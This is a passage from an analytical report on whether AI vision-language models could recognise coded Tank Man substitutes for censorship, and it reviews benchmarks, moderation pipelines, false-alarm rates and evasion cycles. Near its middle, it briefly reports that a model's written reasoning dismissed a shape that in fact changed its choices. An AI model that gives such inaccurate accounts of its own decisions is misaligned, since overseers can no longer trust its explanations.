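Software can look for a hidden shape by comparing outlines, but this doesn't work for relations between objects that stay the same when the outlines change completely. An older experiment suggests why CLIP has difficulty recognising such relations. Cafagna, van Deemter and Gatt (2021), in *What Vision-Language Models 'See' when they See Scenes*, found that CLIP was very good at matching photographs to descriptions of places, such as a baseball field. Its confidence in the description fell as they put grey boxes over one, two and then three of the objects most typical of each scene. If CLIP also recognises the scene in the Tank Man photograph largely from its tanks, replacing them with apples removes most of the visual information it uses.

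*KiVA*, by Yiu, Qraitem and colleagues (2024), tests relations more directly, with visual analogies. A model sees an object before and after a change, such as one toy becoming two. It has to identify the kind of change, then the exact change, and finally pick the picture that shows the same change in a different object. The benchmark contains 4,300 changes of colour, size, number, rotation and reflection. In the easier part, 250 adults were almost perfect, and 42 children aged three to five scored well above chance.

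The researchers tested GPT-o1, GPT-4V, LLaVA-1.5 and MANTIS. The models could often tell what type of change had taken place, but did worse at specifying it and worse again at applying it to a new object. They did best on colour and size, and much worse on number, rotation and reflection. Even GPT-o1, the strongest model, did worse than the children on number and reflection. Telling a model the correct rule didn't fix this. LLaVA-1.5 and MANTIS also reported a change in every pair where nothing had changed, which would be a serious fault in a filter that is supposed to leave harmless pictures alone.

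But the GPT-o1 in that test dates from December 2024, and newer models do much better on a related task. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) took the task from child psychology for *Matching Object or Relation?*. A model sees two sample pictures with the same nonsense label. One might show circles in the order small, large, small, and the other triangles in the same order of size. The model then chooses which of two new pictures should also get the label. One shows squares in the order small, large, small. The other reuses the circles and triangles from the samples but breaks the pattern. A model that matches by arrangement picks the squares, while one that matches by objects picks the familiar shapes. Young children tend to match by objects and adults by arrangement.

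GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the arrangement in every trial. Two smaller models, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, usually picked the familiar objects, choosing the arrangement 32 and 43 per cent of the time. When Minegishi and colleagues asked these two to think step by step, the rates rose to 83 and 100 per cent, so both were able to find the pattern.

This matters for a platform that checks an enormous number of uploads, because small models and quick answers are cheaper. But a model doesn't have to be large to do well. Among the versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 that the researchers tested, the rate rose from 50 per cent for the smallest, which is what guessing would give, to 89 per cent for one with nine billion parameters. A Chinese platform could run a language model of that modest size on its own servers.

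The models did worse when the relation was harder or the picture less tidy. GPT-5.4 fell to 82.5 per cent when the shared relation was equality of number. Small random differences in the colour and size of the shapes took one of the smaller Gemma-4 models from about 75 per cent to about 50, although a larger one still chose the arrangement about 92 per cent of the time when those differences were largest. Real apples also vary in colour and size. More objects made the pattern easier to notice, and InternVL3-14B went from 10 per cent with two objects in each picture to 83 per cent with twenty. By that measure, the pattern would be easier to notice in a picture of a market stall than in one of a banana and four apples.

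Minegishi and colleagues also compared how each layer of the open models represents the pictures. Pictures with the same objects are most alike in the early layers, while pictures with the same relation are most alike in the later ones. The two tendencies compete, and a quick answer reflects whichever is stronger at the end. Disabling the components that favour the relation also made the models worse at ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract grid puzzles, and did so more than disabling components at random. These components therefore seem to process patterns in general, and models could also use them to recognise Tank Man substitutes.

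The test is easier than a filter's task in one important way. The model can compare two samples with different shapes and the same order to infer that it should ignore shape, whereas a filter that has only the 1989 photograph gets a single sample.

Even very recent models still have difficulty judging position in space. *CueClash* (2026) tested models on spatial relations between objects in three-dimensional scenes. From the picture alone, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 86 per cent, Gemini 3.6 Flash 82 and GPT-5.5 78. Without the picture, they scored 46 to 50 per cent. All three scored 93 to 96 per cent when given the objects' coordinates along with the picture, while asking them to reason step by step made almost no difference. The models could evidently interpret most of the relations and made their mistakes in working out depth from a flat image.

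In Widener's photograph the tanks recede diagonally from the man, so a model has to judge depth to see that he is standing in their path. It doesn't have to do this for fruit photographed from above. Recognising a row on a table also requires far less spatial reasoning than a test of spatial imagery. *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 scored 50 per cent on one such test, compared with about 79 for people and 36 for the best model in the original study.

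Neither the coloured-shapes task nor *KiVA* tests the relation at the centre of the Tank Man photograph, in which one party blocks another that could crush it. A small square beside a large one shows a difference in size, not an act of defiance. Perfect scores on the order of sizes are therefore some evidence of how a model would handle fruit in a row, but very little evidence of how it would handle a swan in front of a truck.

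### Seeing, retrieving and linking

A model can recognise an arrangement when asked about it and still fail to mention it unprompted. Many tests measure only whether the model can recognise it when asked. The prompt for a hidden-icon task in *UniG2U-Bench* (2026) states that the picture contains an icon, explains that parts of the background form it, and lists the possible answers. Minegishi's task shows the right answer on the screen next to one alternative. A filter gets no such help unless an employee has already written the rule about rows.

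People also do better when they know there is something to find. In Li's study, 114 people judged six posts each without being told about hidden words, and they recognised between 64 and 89 per cent of the harmful posts, depending on the type of picture and the screen. The four people who were looking for words found at least 95 per cent of them. The two groups had different tasks, so their results aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that even human reviewers miss some substitutes during routine work.

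Nguyen and colleagues tested whether models could retrieve pictures with the same arrangement when nobody had described that arrangement, using 1,000 query pictures and a database of about 28,000. For each query, each model returned the most similar picture by its own measure, and GPT-4o scored the pair from 0 to 10 for shared logic. LPIPS, a measure of visual likeness, averaged 4.56, DINO 5.14 and CLIP 5.91. Nguyen and colleagues' own model, trained on anonymous captions, averaged 6.77. Training CLIP and DINO on the same captions raised their scores, but not to 6.77.

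The gain over CLIP is less than one point on a scale scored by another model, which would be weak evidence by itself. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also asked people which of two retrieved pictures was relationally closer to the query, collecting about 900 answers for each rival method. People preferred the new model's choice in 42.5 to 60.7 per cent of cases, and some of the rest were ties. So training on relations produces a real improvement, but the resulting model is far from a dependable detector.

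Two other details make it less likely that a filter could do this from the banned photograph alone. Nguyen and colleagues had an ordinary Qwen model write an anonymous caption from each single picture, then searched with those captions. The searches scored only 4.86 or 5.33, worse than CLIP without any captions, because the captions kept mentioning the objects. They had also selected half of the pictures in the database for having a transferable pattern. Their selection software keeps only about seven in every thousand pictures from the web, so a much larger share of the pictures a platform searched would have no such pattern.

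Linking an arrangement to one event is another separate ability, which the relational tests can't measure. Minegishi and colleagues used labels such as "XXX" so that the model couldn't draw on prior knowledge, whereas linking fruit to June 1989 depends on such knowledge. The closest case is the set of hidden logos in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, where the model has to connect a shape with a particular company. But substitutes for the Tank Man photograph lack the fixed outline that a company repeats wherever it uses its logo.

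A researcher could test all three abilities with one new photograph of a banana and four apples. To test seeing, they would ask a model whether one object faces a row of similar ones. To test retrieval, they would add the photograph to a large collection and search that collection using the Tank Man picture. To test linking, they would show the model the fruit alone and ask what, if anything, it refers to. Today's best models would very probably pass the first test. A model could pass it and explain the likeness when shown both pictures, but still miss the reference when shown the fruit alone.

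## Experiments on recognising symbols and implied meaning

A model can most easily recognise what a picture symbolises when many people have already made the link in public. For example, it can learn from captions that a dove stands for peace. When someone first used a banana to stand for Tank Man, there were no captions from which a model could learn the link. Most experiments on symbols and metaphors use links that a model could have learned from the web, and only a few test whether it can work out a newly invented symbol.

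### The Spider-Man neuron

In 2005 neuroscientists reported a human brain cell that fired in response to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. According to Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation*, a university course page, it also responded to her dressed as Catwoman, but not to other famous actors. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) looked for something similar in CLIP, a model that places images and text in the same space. A neuron in CLIP is a unit that outputs a number for each input. OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, the company's summary of the research, describes one that responded to a picture of a spider, a picture of the word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man, in costume or drawn.

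The researchers found such units by searching a large collection for the pictures that produced the highest output from a unit, and by using software to generate pictures that maximised that output.

A photograph of a man in a costume and a picture of a printed word have almost no edges, colours or textures in common. A unit that responds to both must be tracking something closer to the subject than to its appearance, so the result is evidence of recognition at the level of concepts. A filter built on CLIP might therefore match a pencil sketch of Tank Man, or a T-shirt with his name on it, to the photograph, which a perceptual hash could not do.

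But CLIP learned from pictures paired with text, and the web is full of Spider-Man photographs, drawings and logos with the same name beside them, so training tends to group them. Four apples in a row have not been repeatedly paired with the name of what they stand for. The Spider-Man unit shows that a model can store an association between very different pictures of a famous subject, but not that it can infer the intended meaning of an unfamiliar picture.

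These associations can also be too broad. OpenAI describes a "finance" unit in CLIP that responded to piggy banks and to the characters "$$$". The researchers got CLIP to classify a dog as a piggy bank by triggering that unit. A filter that relied on a similar unit for Tiananmen might flag anything that often appears alongside the subject online.

Fame affects how well a model learns a reference. *The Persistence of Cultural Memory* (De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic, 2025) tested whether five image generators would produce pictures resembling famous images when given the titles of 767 well-known artworks, albums, films and other works, without their makers' names. "The Dark Side of the Moon", for example, usually produced the prism from Pink Floyd's album cover, not a moon. For works with a single famous image, Google's Imagen 4 evoked the original in 62 per cent of its pictures and Flux Schnell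 in 40 per cent. Models did better with works that were more popular or appeared more often in the training data. The age of the work and how distinctive its title was also mattered.

This evidence is indirect, because a generator turns words into a picture and a filter has to do the reverse. It suggests that models will recognise the Tank Man photograph much better than the duck picture, and the duck picture better than any arrangement of fruit. Censorship may also make filters less effective. A model trained mainly on the Chinese web, where platforms delete the photograph and discussion of it, would have fewer examples of what the substitutes refer to, unless its developer supplied the material separately.

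### Metaphors in advertisements

In 2022, networks still had trouble telling whether a picture contained a metaphor. *MetaCLUE* (Akula, Driscoll and colleagues, 2022) studied this with advertisements, where visual metaphors are common. The researchers started with 8,480 adverts that an earlier project had marked as symbolic, meaning they referred to ideas such as fun or adventure. Five annotators voted on whether each one contained a metaphor. At least three voted yes for 5,061 of them, which left 3,419 symbolic adverts without a metaphor. The researchers also collected 3,000 literal adverts for comparison. Annotators then wrote out each metaphor in the form "A is as B as C", as in "cigarettes are as harmful as bullets".

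The best classifier separated metaphorical adverts from literal ones with 81.2 per cent accuracy, but from other symbolic adverts with only 67.0 per cent. Always choosing the more common class would have scored 57.1 and 51.6 per cent respectively. A likely reason is that literal adverts often look like plain pictures of a product, while metaphorical and other symbolic adverts both look staged. A classifier can learn to spot staging from surface features, but to tell the two staged kinds apart it has to work out whether the picture compares one thing with another.

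A banana facing four apples looks staged too, but so do many innocent photographs of food.

Akula and colleagues also tested whether models could match a metaphorical advert to its sentence. The largest CLIP model they used picked the right sentence out of 50 in 76.7 per cent of cases when the 49 wrong ones came from random other adverts. Accuracy fell to 39.9 per cent when the wrong sentences kept A and B and changed only C, the thing to which the advert compares its subject. When CLIP had to choose between the correct sentence and the same sentence with A and C swapped, it scored 43.1 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

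These results suggest that CLIP was mostly matching words to prominent objects. In a Tank Man substitute, C is the 1989 confrontation, and an abstract analogue contains no object that a model could match to it.

Later models reason much better, but that alone hasn't solved the problem. *MetaphorStar* (2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro still struggled with questions about image metaphors, despite doing very well on logical tasks. As with hidden words, training on labelled examples helped a great deal. Training on such questions raised the performance of the paper's own models by an average of 82.6 per cent on a benchmark of implied meanings.

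### A preference for the literal

The earlier yes-or-no formula comes from a study of idioms by He, which measured how strongly models prefer a literal reading. The test used 100 English compounds, such as "night owl", that have both a literal and an idiomatic meaning, with one picture for each meaning. A model scored how well each picture fitted the phrase alone, and its bias was the literal score minus the idiomatic score. InternVL3, an open vision-language model, gave the literal picture of a night owl 0.92 and the idiomatic one 0.55, a bias of 0.37 towards the literal.

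All eight models in the study leaned towards the literal meaning of the typical phrase. The researcher then had an image generator redraw the pictures as simple, flat icons, and three people checked that each icon kept its meaning. With the icons, the preference was weaker in every model but didn't disappear. It fell from 0.241 to 0.162 for the embedding model SigLIP 2 and from 0.058 to 0.014 for GPT-5. The two models produce their scores in different ways, so only the change within each model is meaningful.

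A preference for literal images may not be a fault when the phrase appears without context, since an owl at night fits "night owl" well. Some literalness also helps a filter, because a picture of fruit is nearly always just a picture of fruit. But it also makes the filter less likely to detect the rare picture in which the fruit stands for something else.

In a second test, He told the models which meaning to look for and asked them to choose the right picture from five. Random guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time.

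| Models | Correct with detailed pictures | Correct with icons |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding models | 42.3% | 58.7% |
| Open vision-language models | 61.8% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78.5% | 91.3% |

When given the meaning, the commercial models could usually find the picture that expressed it. A censor who tells a model what to look for gives it much the same task. The models also did better with icons, perhaps because icons leave out distracting detail, although He acknowledges that the models may have been more familiar with that style of drawing. A photograph of fruit on a bare table has the simple composition of an icon but the textures of a detailed picture, so it isn't clear which column better predicts how well a model would interpret it.

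Models also rely on common expectations when a picture contradicts them. *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) tested models on such pictures, and the best commercial model answered about 60 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 96 per cent for people. A banana facing some apples is physically possible, but a model with strong expectations about fruit is likely to interpret the picture only as fruit.

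### Objects that evoke an unnamed idea

A candle refers to 4 June by *metonymy*, in which something evokes an idea it is associated with but need not resemble. Ghosh, Liu and Jiang built a test of metonymy called ViMET in *A Computational Approach to Visual Metonymy* (2026). A language model listed objects connected with a concept, then described a scene containing some of them without naming the concept. An image generator then drew the scene. For "artist", the picture might show a canvas and brushes but no person.

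ViMET has 2,000 pictures, half realistic and half stylised, that stand for 1,000 concepts. Each picture has four possible answers, and the wrong ones are close to the right one in appearance or meaning. In one picture, an old man, an hourglass and a child in the sand stand for "age", and the wrong answers are "recuperation", "contentment" and "disability".

People answered 86.9 per cent of the questions correctly. The best of nine models, the 78-billion-parameter InternVL3, reached 65.9 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 65.2. Guessing would give 25 per cent. Size made little difference. Meta's Llama 3.2 scored 61.2 per cent with 11 billion parameters and 62.7 with 90 billion. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

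Ghosh and colleagues sorted 250 of the responses by the type of association involved.

| Association | Models correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic, such as a dove for peace | 76.3% | 92.1% |
| Cultural, such as objects from Japanese culture for Japan | 66.6% | 88.3% |
| Contextual, such as a whiteboard and projector for teaching | 54.5% | 75.2% |

A dove has one well-known symbolic meaning, while a whiteboard and projector could equally suggest a business presentation. People found contextual associations hardest too, so some of the difficulty comes from the pictures themselves.

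A candle is a common symbol of mourning, but linking it to 4 June requires knowledge of a vigil in a particular city. *Looking Beyond the Obvious* (Mago, Mettes and Rudinac, 2025), a survey of research on abstract concepts in video, similarly points out that a system can recognise a crowd but still need information about people's intentions and social setting to tell a protest from a celebration.

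### Describing the picture before judging it

Moderators can also make a model look for hidden meanings step by step. *VMODA* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that does this for pornography, violence, gore and hateful memes. An employee writes a rule, and a vision-language model decides whether the picture breaks it, so the system needs no training on examples of banned images.

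VMODA first sharpens the picture, zooms in on the objects and reads any text. The model then checks the text, the whole picture and each enlarged region against the rule. If it finds no violation, the model describes the objects, then their positions, actions and interactions, and finally any possible metaphor, contrast, symbolism or allegory. Each description builds on the earlier ones, and the model checks the rule again after each. A separate language model then reads all the descriptions and makes a final decision. VMODA flags the picture if it finds a violation at any stage.

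Suppose the rule is "images must not allude to the events of June 1989" and somebody uploads the banana and four apples. The picture passes the early checks because it has no text and neither the whole scene nor the enlarged apples look political. The object description might read "one banana and four red apples", and the next description might add that the apples are in a row with the banana in front of the first one. Asked about symbolism, the model might suggest an individual confronting a group, or perhaps a message about a varied diet. The later checks can help only if the model connects that confrontation with 1989.

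One of VMODA's precautions could prevent this. If a description is vague or the model refuses to give one, VMODA collects several answers and has a language model combine them. VMODA instructs it to verify the names of any people or events and leave out anything based on emotion or suggestion. This should reduce invented meanings, but it might also remove a tentative mention of Tank Man.

Under the earlier rule about rows, VMODA could instead flag the fruit as soon as it checked the whole picture, before it described any symbolism.

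Bao and colleagues report accuracy up to 54.3 percentage points higher than that of existing tools. That figure matches their results on 300 video frames of school bullying, where VMODA with GPT-4o reached 95.0 per cent and the best commercial tool reached 40.7 per cent. But those frames show visible aggression, not symbols. Every frame also broke the rule, so a filter that flagged everything would have scored 100 per cent.

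The tests on memes are more relevant because many hateful memes depend on an implied meaning. The table compares VMODA's accuracy with that of the same models when asked directly.

| Model | Facebook memes, asked directly | Facebook memes, VMODA | Covid-19 memes, asked directly | Covid-19 memes, VMODA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.1% | 68.8% | 65.8% | 74.4% |
| MiniCPM-V | 53.9% | 69.7% | 43.8% | 67.0% |

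The weaker model gained much more. With GPT-4o on the Facebook memes, VMODA caught slightly fewer of the hateful ones, 56.9 per cent compared with 59.2, but its accuracy rose because it flagged fewer innocent memes. On the Covid-19 memes, it caught more of the harmful ones, 82.0 per cent compared with 77.7.

The stages that use descriptions accounted for between 27.8 and 88.8 per cent of the harmful memes that VMODA caught. This range includes memes that it flagged after a plain description of the objects, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of asking about symbolism. Memes also usually include text, unlike a picture of a row of apples.

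Bao and colleagues also tested how much the rule matters by replacing the one about school bullying with a general one about violence. Detection of the bullying frames fell from 95.0 to 67.8 per cent with GPT-4o and from 78.0 to 36.3 per cent with MiniCPM-V, although both rules prohibited violence and the pictures and steps stayed the same. A vague rule against "subversive pictures" would probably leave even more pictures undetected.

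A filter for rows might be trained on labelled examples, and systems trained this way have a similar weakness. Pro-Cap, an earlier meme detector, reached 77.7 per cent accuracy on Covid-19 memes after training on memes of that type, but only 61.1 per cent on the Facebook set.

### Known and newly invented symbols

ViMET's pictures were new when Ghosh and colleagues tested the models, so the models couldn't have memorised them. But the connection between a gavel and a judge and the meaning of "night owl" are both old. New pictures of familiar associations test whether a model can apply what it has learned, not whether it can work out a symbol that has no established meaning.

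*A Heart Means Recursion* (Tartaglini, Wu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing that. One model made a picture, without using words, to convey an abstract concept or a three-sentence story, and a second model chose the intended meaning from four options. The experiment used recent models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. When the first model could draw freely, the second chose correctly at the first attempt in 91.2 per cent of games. In one successful game, the picture stood for a story about a knight who takes a thorn out of a dragon's paw.

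The success rate fell to 47.8 per cent when the sender could use only simple coloured shapes from a fixed set. In nearly a third of those games, the receiver still hadn't found the answer after five attempts by the sender. An abstract analogue is more like these shapes than a free drawing, because its maker has to tell a story with objects that look nothing like the characters.

These are the best results here for recognising new symbols, and they are strong evidence that models can interpret symbols they don't already know. But the sender was trying to be understood, and the receiver knew the picture had a meaning. As in ViMET, the right answer was always among the four options. A platform could give its model a similar list of banned events, but it would have to add "none of these", which is the right answer for almost every upload. Tartaglini and colleagues didn't include innocent pictures.

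The most famous substitutes are poor tests of whether a model can interpret new symbols. A model that identifies the duck picture may be repeating an article about it, and the same has been true of the banana and four apples since Xiao's report.

A pepper mill facing four staplers would make a better test, provided nobody has posted one already. But a model might still recognise it because articles about earlier substitutes had taught it that people replace the tanks with other objects. Recognising the image this way would be enough for a censor's purposes and would fit the weak reading of Lennon Chang's claim. Testing the strong reading would require a model that had learned about the photograph but had never encountered an account of its substitutes, and none of these experiments used one.

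Asking the model how it reached its answer wouldn't settle this. In another experiment, Tartaglini and colleagues gave models a simple coding problem and an irrelevant coloured shape. A red heart made Claude Opus 4.7 switch from one valid programming method to another every time. Gemini 3.1 Pro also changed its choices in response to various shapes, but in 71.5 per cent of those cases its written reasoning dismissed the shape as irrelevant. A model that flags the staplers could explain its decision just as unreliably.

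## False alarms, human review and new substitutes

Almost every upload that a platform checks is innocent. A broad filter that catches substitutes therefore also flags innocent pictures, and people have to spend time reviewing them.

### Rare substitutes and frequent mistakes

Suppose a filter flags 90 per cent of substitutes and 0.1 per cent of innocent pictures. Both figures are invented. The chance P that a flagged picture really is a substitute also depends on the *base rate*, the share of all uploads that are substitutes. With d for the detection rate, f for the false-alarm rate and b for the base rate,

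P = db / (db + f(1 − b))

The table applies this to a million uploads, with invented base rates for an ordinary month and for early June.

| | Ordinary month, one upload in a million | Early June, one in ten thousand |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes posted | 1 | 100 |
| Substitutes flagged | 0.9 | 90 |
| Innocent pictures flagged | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Chance that a flag is right | 0.09% | 8% |

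The filter works equally well in both columns. Its flags are about ninety times more likely to be right in June only because there are more substitutes to find. If somebody posts the same photograph of a banana and four apples in October and on 3 June, the software may give it the same score both times, but the platform has much more reason to suspect the June upload.

Whether 8 per cent is enough to justify deletion depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does to the platform. If a missed substitute does harm M and a wrongful deletion does harm F, deleting has the lower expected harm when PM is greater than (1 − P)F. A company that considers a miss a hundred times as bad as a wrongful deletion should delete anything with more than about a 1 per cent probability of being a substitute. It would remove the fruit in June and leave it up in October. A company that considers the two mistakes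 equally bad would need a probability above 50 per cent, and would leave the fruit up in both months.

Chinese platforms are closer to the first company, because they are liable for what they miss and lose very little by removing an innocent picture. They can also lower the threshold at which the filter flags a picture. If doing so raised detection to 98 per cent and false alarms to 2 per cent, the filter would catch eight more substitutes per million uploads in early June and flag about 19,000 more innocent pictures. A censor might accept that, but few companies would if they had to justify each removal.

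False alarms don't affect all innocent users equally. A filter that looks for rows of similar objects will rarely flag a portrait or a sunset, but it may often flag a greengrocer's photos of produce. If one upload in a hundred shows such a row and all the false alarms fall on those uploads, an overall false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent means that the filter flags one in ten of them.

The rate of wrongful removals at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, depends heavily on whether they are counted as a share of all posts or of all removals. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put wrongful removals at less than 0.1 per cent of everything people posted in a quarter. Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*, a news aggregator's summary of Meta's report for the third quarter of 2025, gives a precision of just over 90 per cent on Facebook, so nearly one removal in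 ten was a mistake. It counts more than 36 million mistakes on Facebook in that quarter.

Meta has also tried a stricter standard for removal. After it relaxed its policies in January 2025, it said it had halved its mistakes. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that the prevalence of violent content rose from 0.06–0.07 per cent to 0.09 per cent over the same period, and that Meta attributed this partly to its effort to make fewer mistakes. Social Media Today pointed out that a company that removes far less will make fewer wrongful removals anyway. Better software can ease the trade-off. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* credits language models with reducing the prevalence of nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11 per cent in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08 per cent by mid-2026. But prevalence only measures what the filters missed,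 so the fall doesn't show whether the models also removed more innocent posts.

### What reviewers can correct

A platform could have people check every flag before it deletes anything. With 100 million picture uploads a day, the stricter setting would produce about 109,000 flags a day in early June. One search-engine employee described a workload of 10,000 items a day per reviewer. At that rate, eleven reviewers could check every flag, but they would have less than four seconds per picture in a ten-hour shift. The looser setting would produce about two million flags a day and require 200 reviewers.

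Suppose those reviewers confirm 80 per cent of the real substitutes and wrongly confirm 1 per cent of the innocent pictures. Under the stricter setting, for every million uploads in early June, the platform would delete 72 substitutes and ten innocent pictures, a good result for a censor. In an ordinary month it would delete fewer than one substitute but still ten innocent pictures. Reviewers who see thousands of harmless fruit bowls for each real case may also stop looking carefully. A company that follows a rule like "Delete first. Review later." may restore an innocent picture only after the anniversary, if at all.

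A loose threshold makes more sense where the base rate is high. *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* (Wilde, 2026) describes experimental classifiers that German prosecutors tested on material already seized from suspects in child abuse cases. The classifiers had a false-positive rate of 5 to 7 per cent, and the images they flagged included flowers. The prosecutors accepted this because overlooking evidence would be worse, and they were searching a small amount of material that they had good reason to suspect. On the imaginary platform above, a rate of 5 per cent would flag five million innocent pictures a day.

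### How a substitute becomes detectable

A new substitute has an advantage because no blocklist or training set contains it. But it has to spread to have any effect, and people who miss the reference usually need an explanation, which censors can read too. Steinfeld (2014), in *A meme is worth a thousand (banned) words in China*, found that Tank Man pictures made with tractors, Lego, rubber ducks and heads of Mao kept appearing around the 25th anniversary of the massacre. She thought such memes gave people a few hours or days before the censors stepped in.

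The next step is better documented for text than for pictures. According to a leaked document reported in VICE's *‘Adolf Xitler’ Among 500 Banned Nicknames for China’s President*, which VICE could not independently verify, moderators at Xiaohongshu, a lifestyle app similar to Instagram, found 564 nicknames and sensitive terms for Xi Jinping within two months of 2020, about nine a day. They searched the wider internet as well as their own platform, and blocked the terms before they could spread there. Mezha (2022), summarising the VICE report, adds that staff kept "public sentiment diaries" of news that might become popular and chose the keywords to ban by hand. Eric Liu, who moderated Weibo in 2011, told VICE that staff at the time deleted what they were told to and made no such predictions.

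In this case, people discovered the new references, and software then searched for them. Companies can also train models on what people find, as Baidu does with its reviewers' decisions. TechCrunch's *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine* describes a database of 133,000 examples fed into a language model built to flag sensitive content. The examples the article mentions are written complaints and news reports, so they are weak evidence about pictures.

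Users respond to blocking by inventing new substitutes. In 2022 Weibo and the video site Bilibili announced a crackdown on deliberate "typos", but Language Log's *Typos as a means for circumventing censorship* quotes an observation that the language of evasion was still developing. China Digital Times reports that nicknames for Xi Jinping became more obscure as evasion grew harder. In one popular joke, a man asks a genie to "make blah-blah-blah blah-blah-blah". Many readers took the first three syllables to mean Xi Jinping and the rest to mean something like "step down soon".

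That joke is almost impossible to put on a list of keywords, and a reader who doesn't already expect a joke about Xi won't understand it either. Censors can therefore benefit when people switch to a new substitute, even if the filter misses it. If people replace the ducks with a pepper mill and some staplers, the picture may stay online for a week, but few of the people who see it will think of 1989.

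### Known and new substitutes

Because of this cycle, a filter may be very good at finding last year's substitutes but poor at finding this year's. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this difference for harmful memes in *All Changes May Have Invariant Principles*. They collected memes from Twitter in 2025 and tested detectors on each quarter's set, using examples from either the same quarter or the previous one.

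The two detectors were RA-HMD, an earlier system trained on labelled memes, and GPT-4o combined with the researchers' own method, RepMD. RepMD takes past memes that several models misjudged and uses a larger model to work out how each one was made, including what the maker replaced and why. It stores these steps and retrieves the relevant ones when a new meme arrives. The table gives the percentage of memes each system judged correctly.

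| Memes tested | RA-HMD, same quarter's examples | RA-HMD, previous quarter's | GPT-4o with RepMD, same quarter's | GPT-4o with RepMD, previous quarter's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–June | 44.9 | 31.2 | 60 | 65 |
| July–September | 51.5 | 40.0 | 66 | 65 |
| October–December | 55.2 | 44.1 | 80 | 78 |

RA-HMD lost 11 to 14 points when its examples were one quarter old, while RepMD lost almost nothing. Each test had only 100 memes, and RA-HMD often did worse than random guessing, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The contrast is still informative, because RepMD stored ways of making substitutes, which people reuse for longer than the quickly changing elements that RA-HMD had learned to associate with harmful memes.

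In memes quite similar to the Tank Man case, some Minecraft players replace real weapons with the game's exploding monster and fire-lighting tool. GPT-4o judged 31 of 50 such memes correctly on its own, and 47 of 50 when given stored analyses of earlier memes. A platform that had analysed the ducks and cigarette boxes might improve similarly on apples, but would be much less likely to improve on the swan in front of a truck, which uses a different idea. Jiang and colleagues say that 5 per cent of RepMD's remaining errors came from memes with completely new ideas. That figure could be low because the test contained few such memes, so it doesn't show what share of them RepMD catches.

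Wilde argues that nobody can properly measure how well a filter performs on new material. With a blocklist, a tester can alter the listed images and count how many the filter still finds. Substitutes that nobody has recognised have no labels to test against, and nobody can assemble a representative sample of them. Splitting the examples by date, as Jiang and colleagues did, partly solves this problem, but their sample still includes only memes whose meaning the annotators recognised. Checking random uploads wouldn't help much. If one upload in a million were a substitute, reviewers would have to study about ten million pictures to find ten, and they would have to recognise all ten.

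The same distinction helps explain a dispute about scanning for child abuse images in Europe. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *EU academic letter response* points out that the "false positive apocalypse" critics predicted from PhotoDNA, a widely used image-matching tool, never came. Scientists who signed a 2025 letter, quoted by CyberInsider, said that no algorithm could detect unknown abuse images without making many errors. Both can be right, because PhotoDNA looks for copies of known images. A platform that has matched copies of the Tank Man photograph for years without much trouble still knows very little about how many mistakes a filter for rows would make.

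### Effects on speech

At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, the imaginary platform would wrongly flag 100,000 pictures a day. The wrongly flagged pictures tend to resemble the banned subject, which matters more than the loss of an everyday photograph. Chinese filters have blocked tourists' snapshots of Tiananmen Square, and Alibaba's service refused some requests about foreign protests, which suggests that pictures of news and history are at greater risk than most.

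A platform can also limit a post without deleting it. Before the 2014 anniversary, a researcher at the University of Hong Kong's China Media Project posted on Weibo a photograph of a milk carton with the expiry date 04/06/14, and wrote that it had not expired yet. Steinfeld reports that more than 3,000 people viewed the post but nobody could share or comment on it.

Nobody can count the posts that people decide not to write. A news worker in Beijing told Steinfeld in 2014 that a "chill" had spread online and wondered whether Chinese people had become more subdued. This is one man's impression, but a filter can plausibly have that effect even if it works poorly, as long as users believe it works. Critics of censorship can strengthen that belief. OECD's *Chinese AI Censorship Erases Tiananmen History*, an AI-generated entry in the organisation's database of AI incidents, states that the system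 "flags" metaphors such as a banana and four apples. Xiao wrote only that the system could flag them. Somebody who reads the stronger version has less reason to try posting such images.

Deletion can also backfire. When Li Jiaqi's livestream stopped, his audience had a reason to ask what was wrong with an ice cream, and the answer was the event the censors wanted them to forget. The more pictures of ordinary objects a filter removes, the more people have a reason to ask. Hiding a post from everyone except its author avoids this, which may be one reason platforms do it.

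### Coded hate

The people who make Tank Man substitutes are sympathetic figures, but others use the same technique to spread racism. TikTok users have posted AI-generated videos that use monkeys and gorillas to mock Black people, and one with a gorilla in a pink wig reached 3.9 million views before the platform removed it. *AnimalFarm* (Chu, Leng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether filters can detect this kind of image. The researchers took 65 hateful scenes from the message board 4chan and from Wikimedia Commons, and had image generators replace the people with cats, rabbits, foxes, pigs or Labubu, a popular toy character, while keeping the racist props, clothing and settings.

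GPT-5.5 caught 73.9 per cent of the 4,370 pictures, Gemini 3.1 Flash 67.7 per cent and Claude Haiku 4.5 42.5 per cent. Of two specialised safety classifiers, Q16 caught 57.0 per cent and LlavaGuard 28.0 per cent. Q16 gave one anti-Asian caricature a hatefulness score of 0.734 when the subject was a human and 0.342 when it was a cat. Annotators had seen the human versions before they labelled the animal ones, so an ordinary viewer might not recognise the insult in every picture either.

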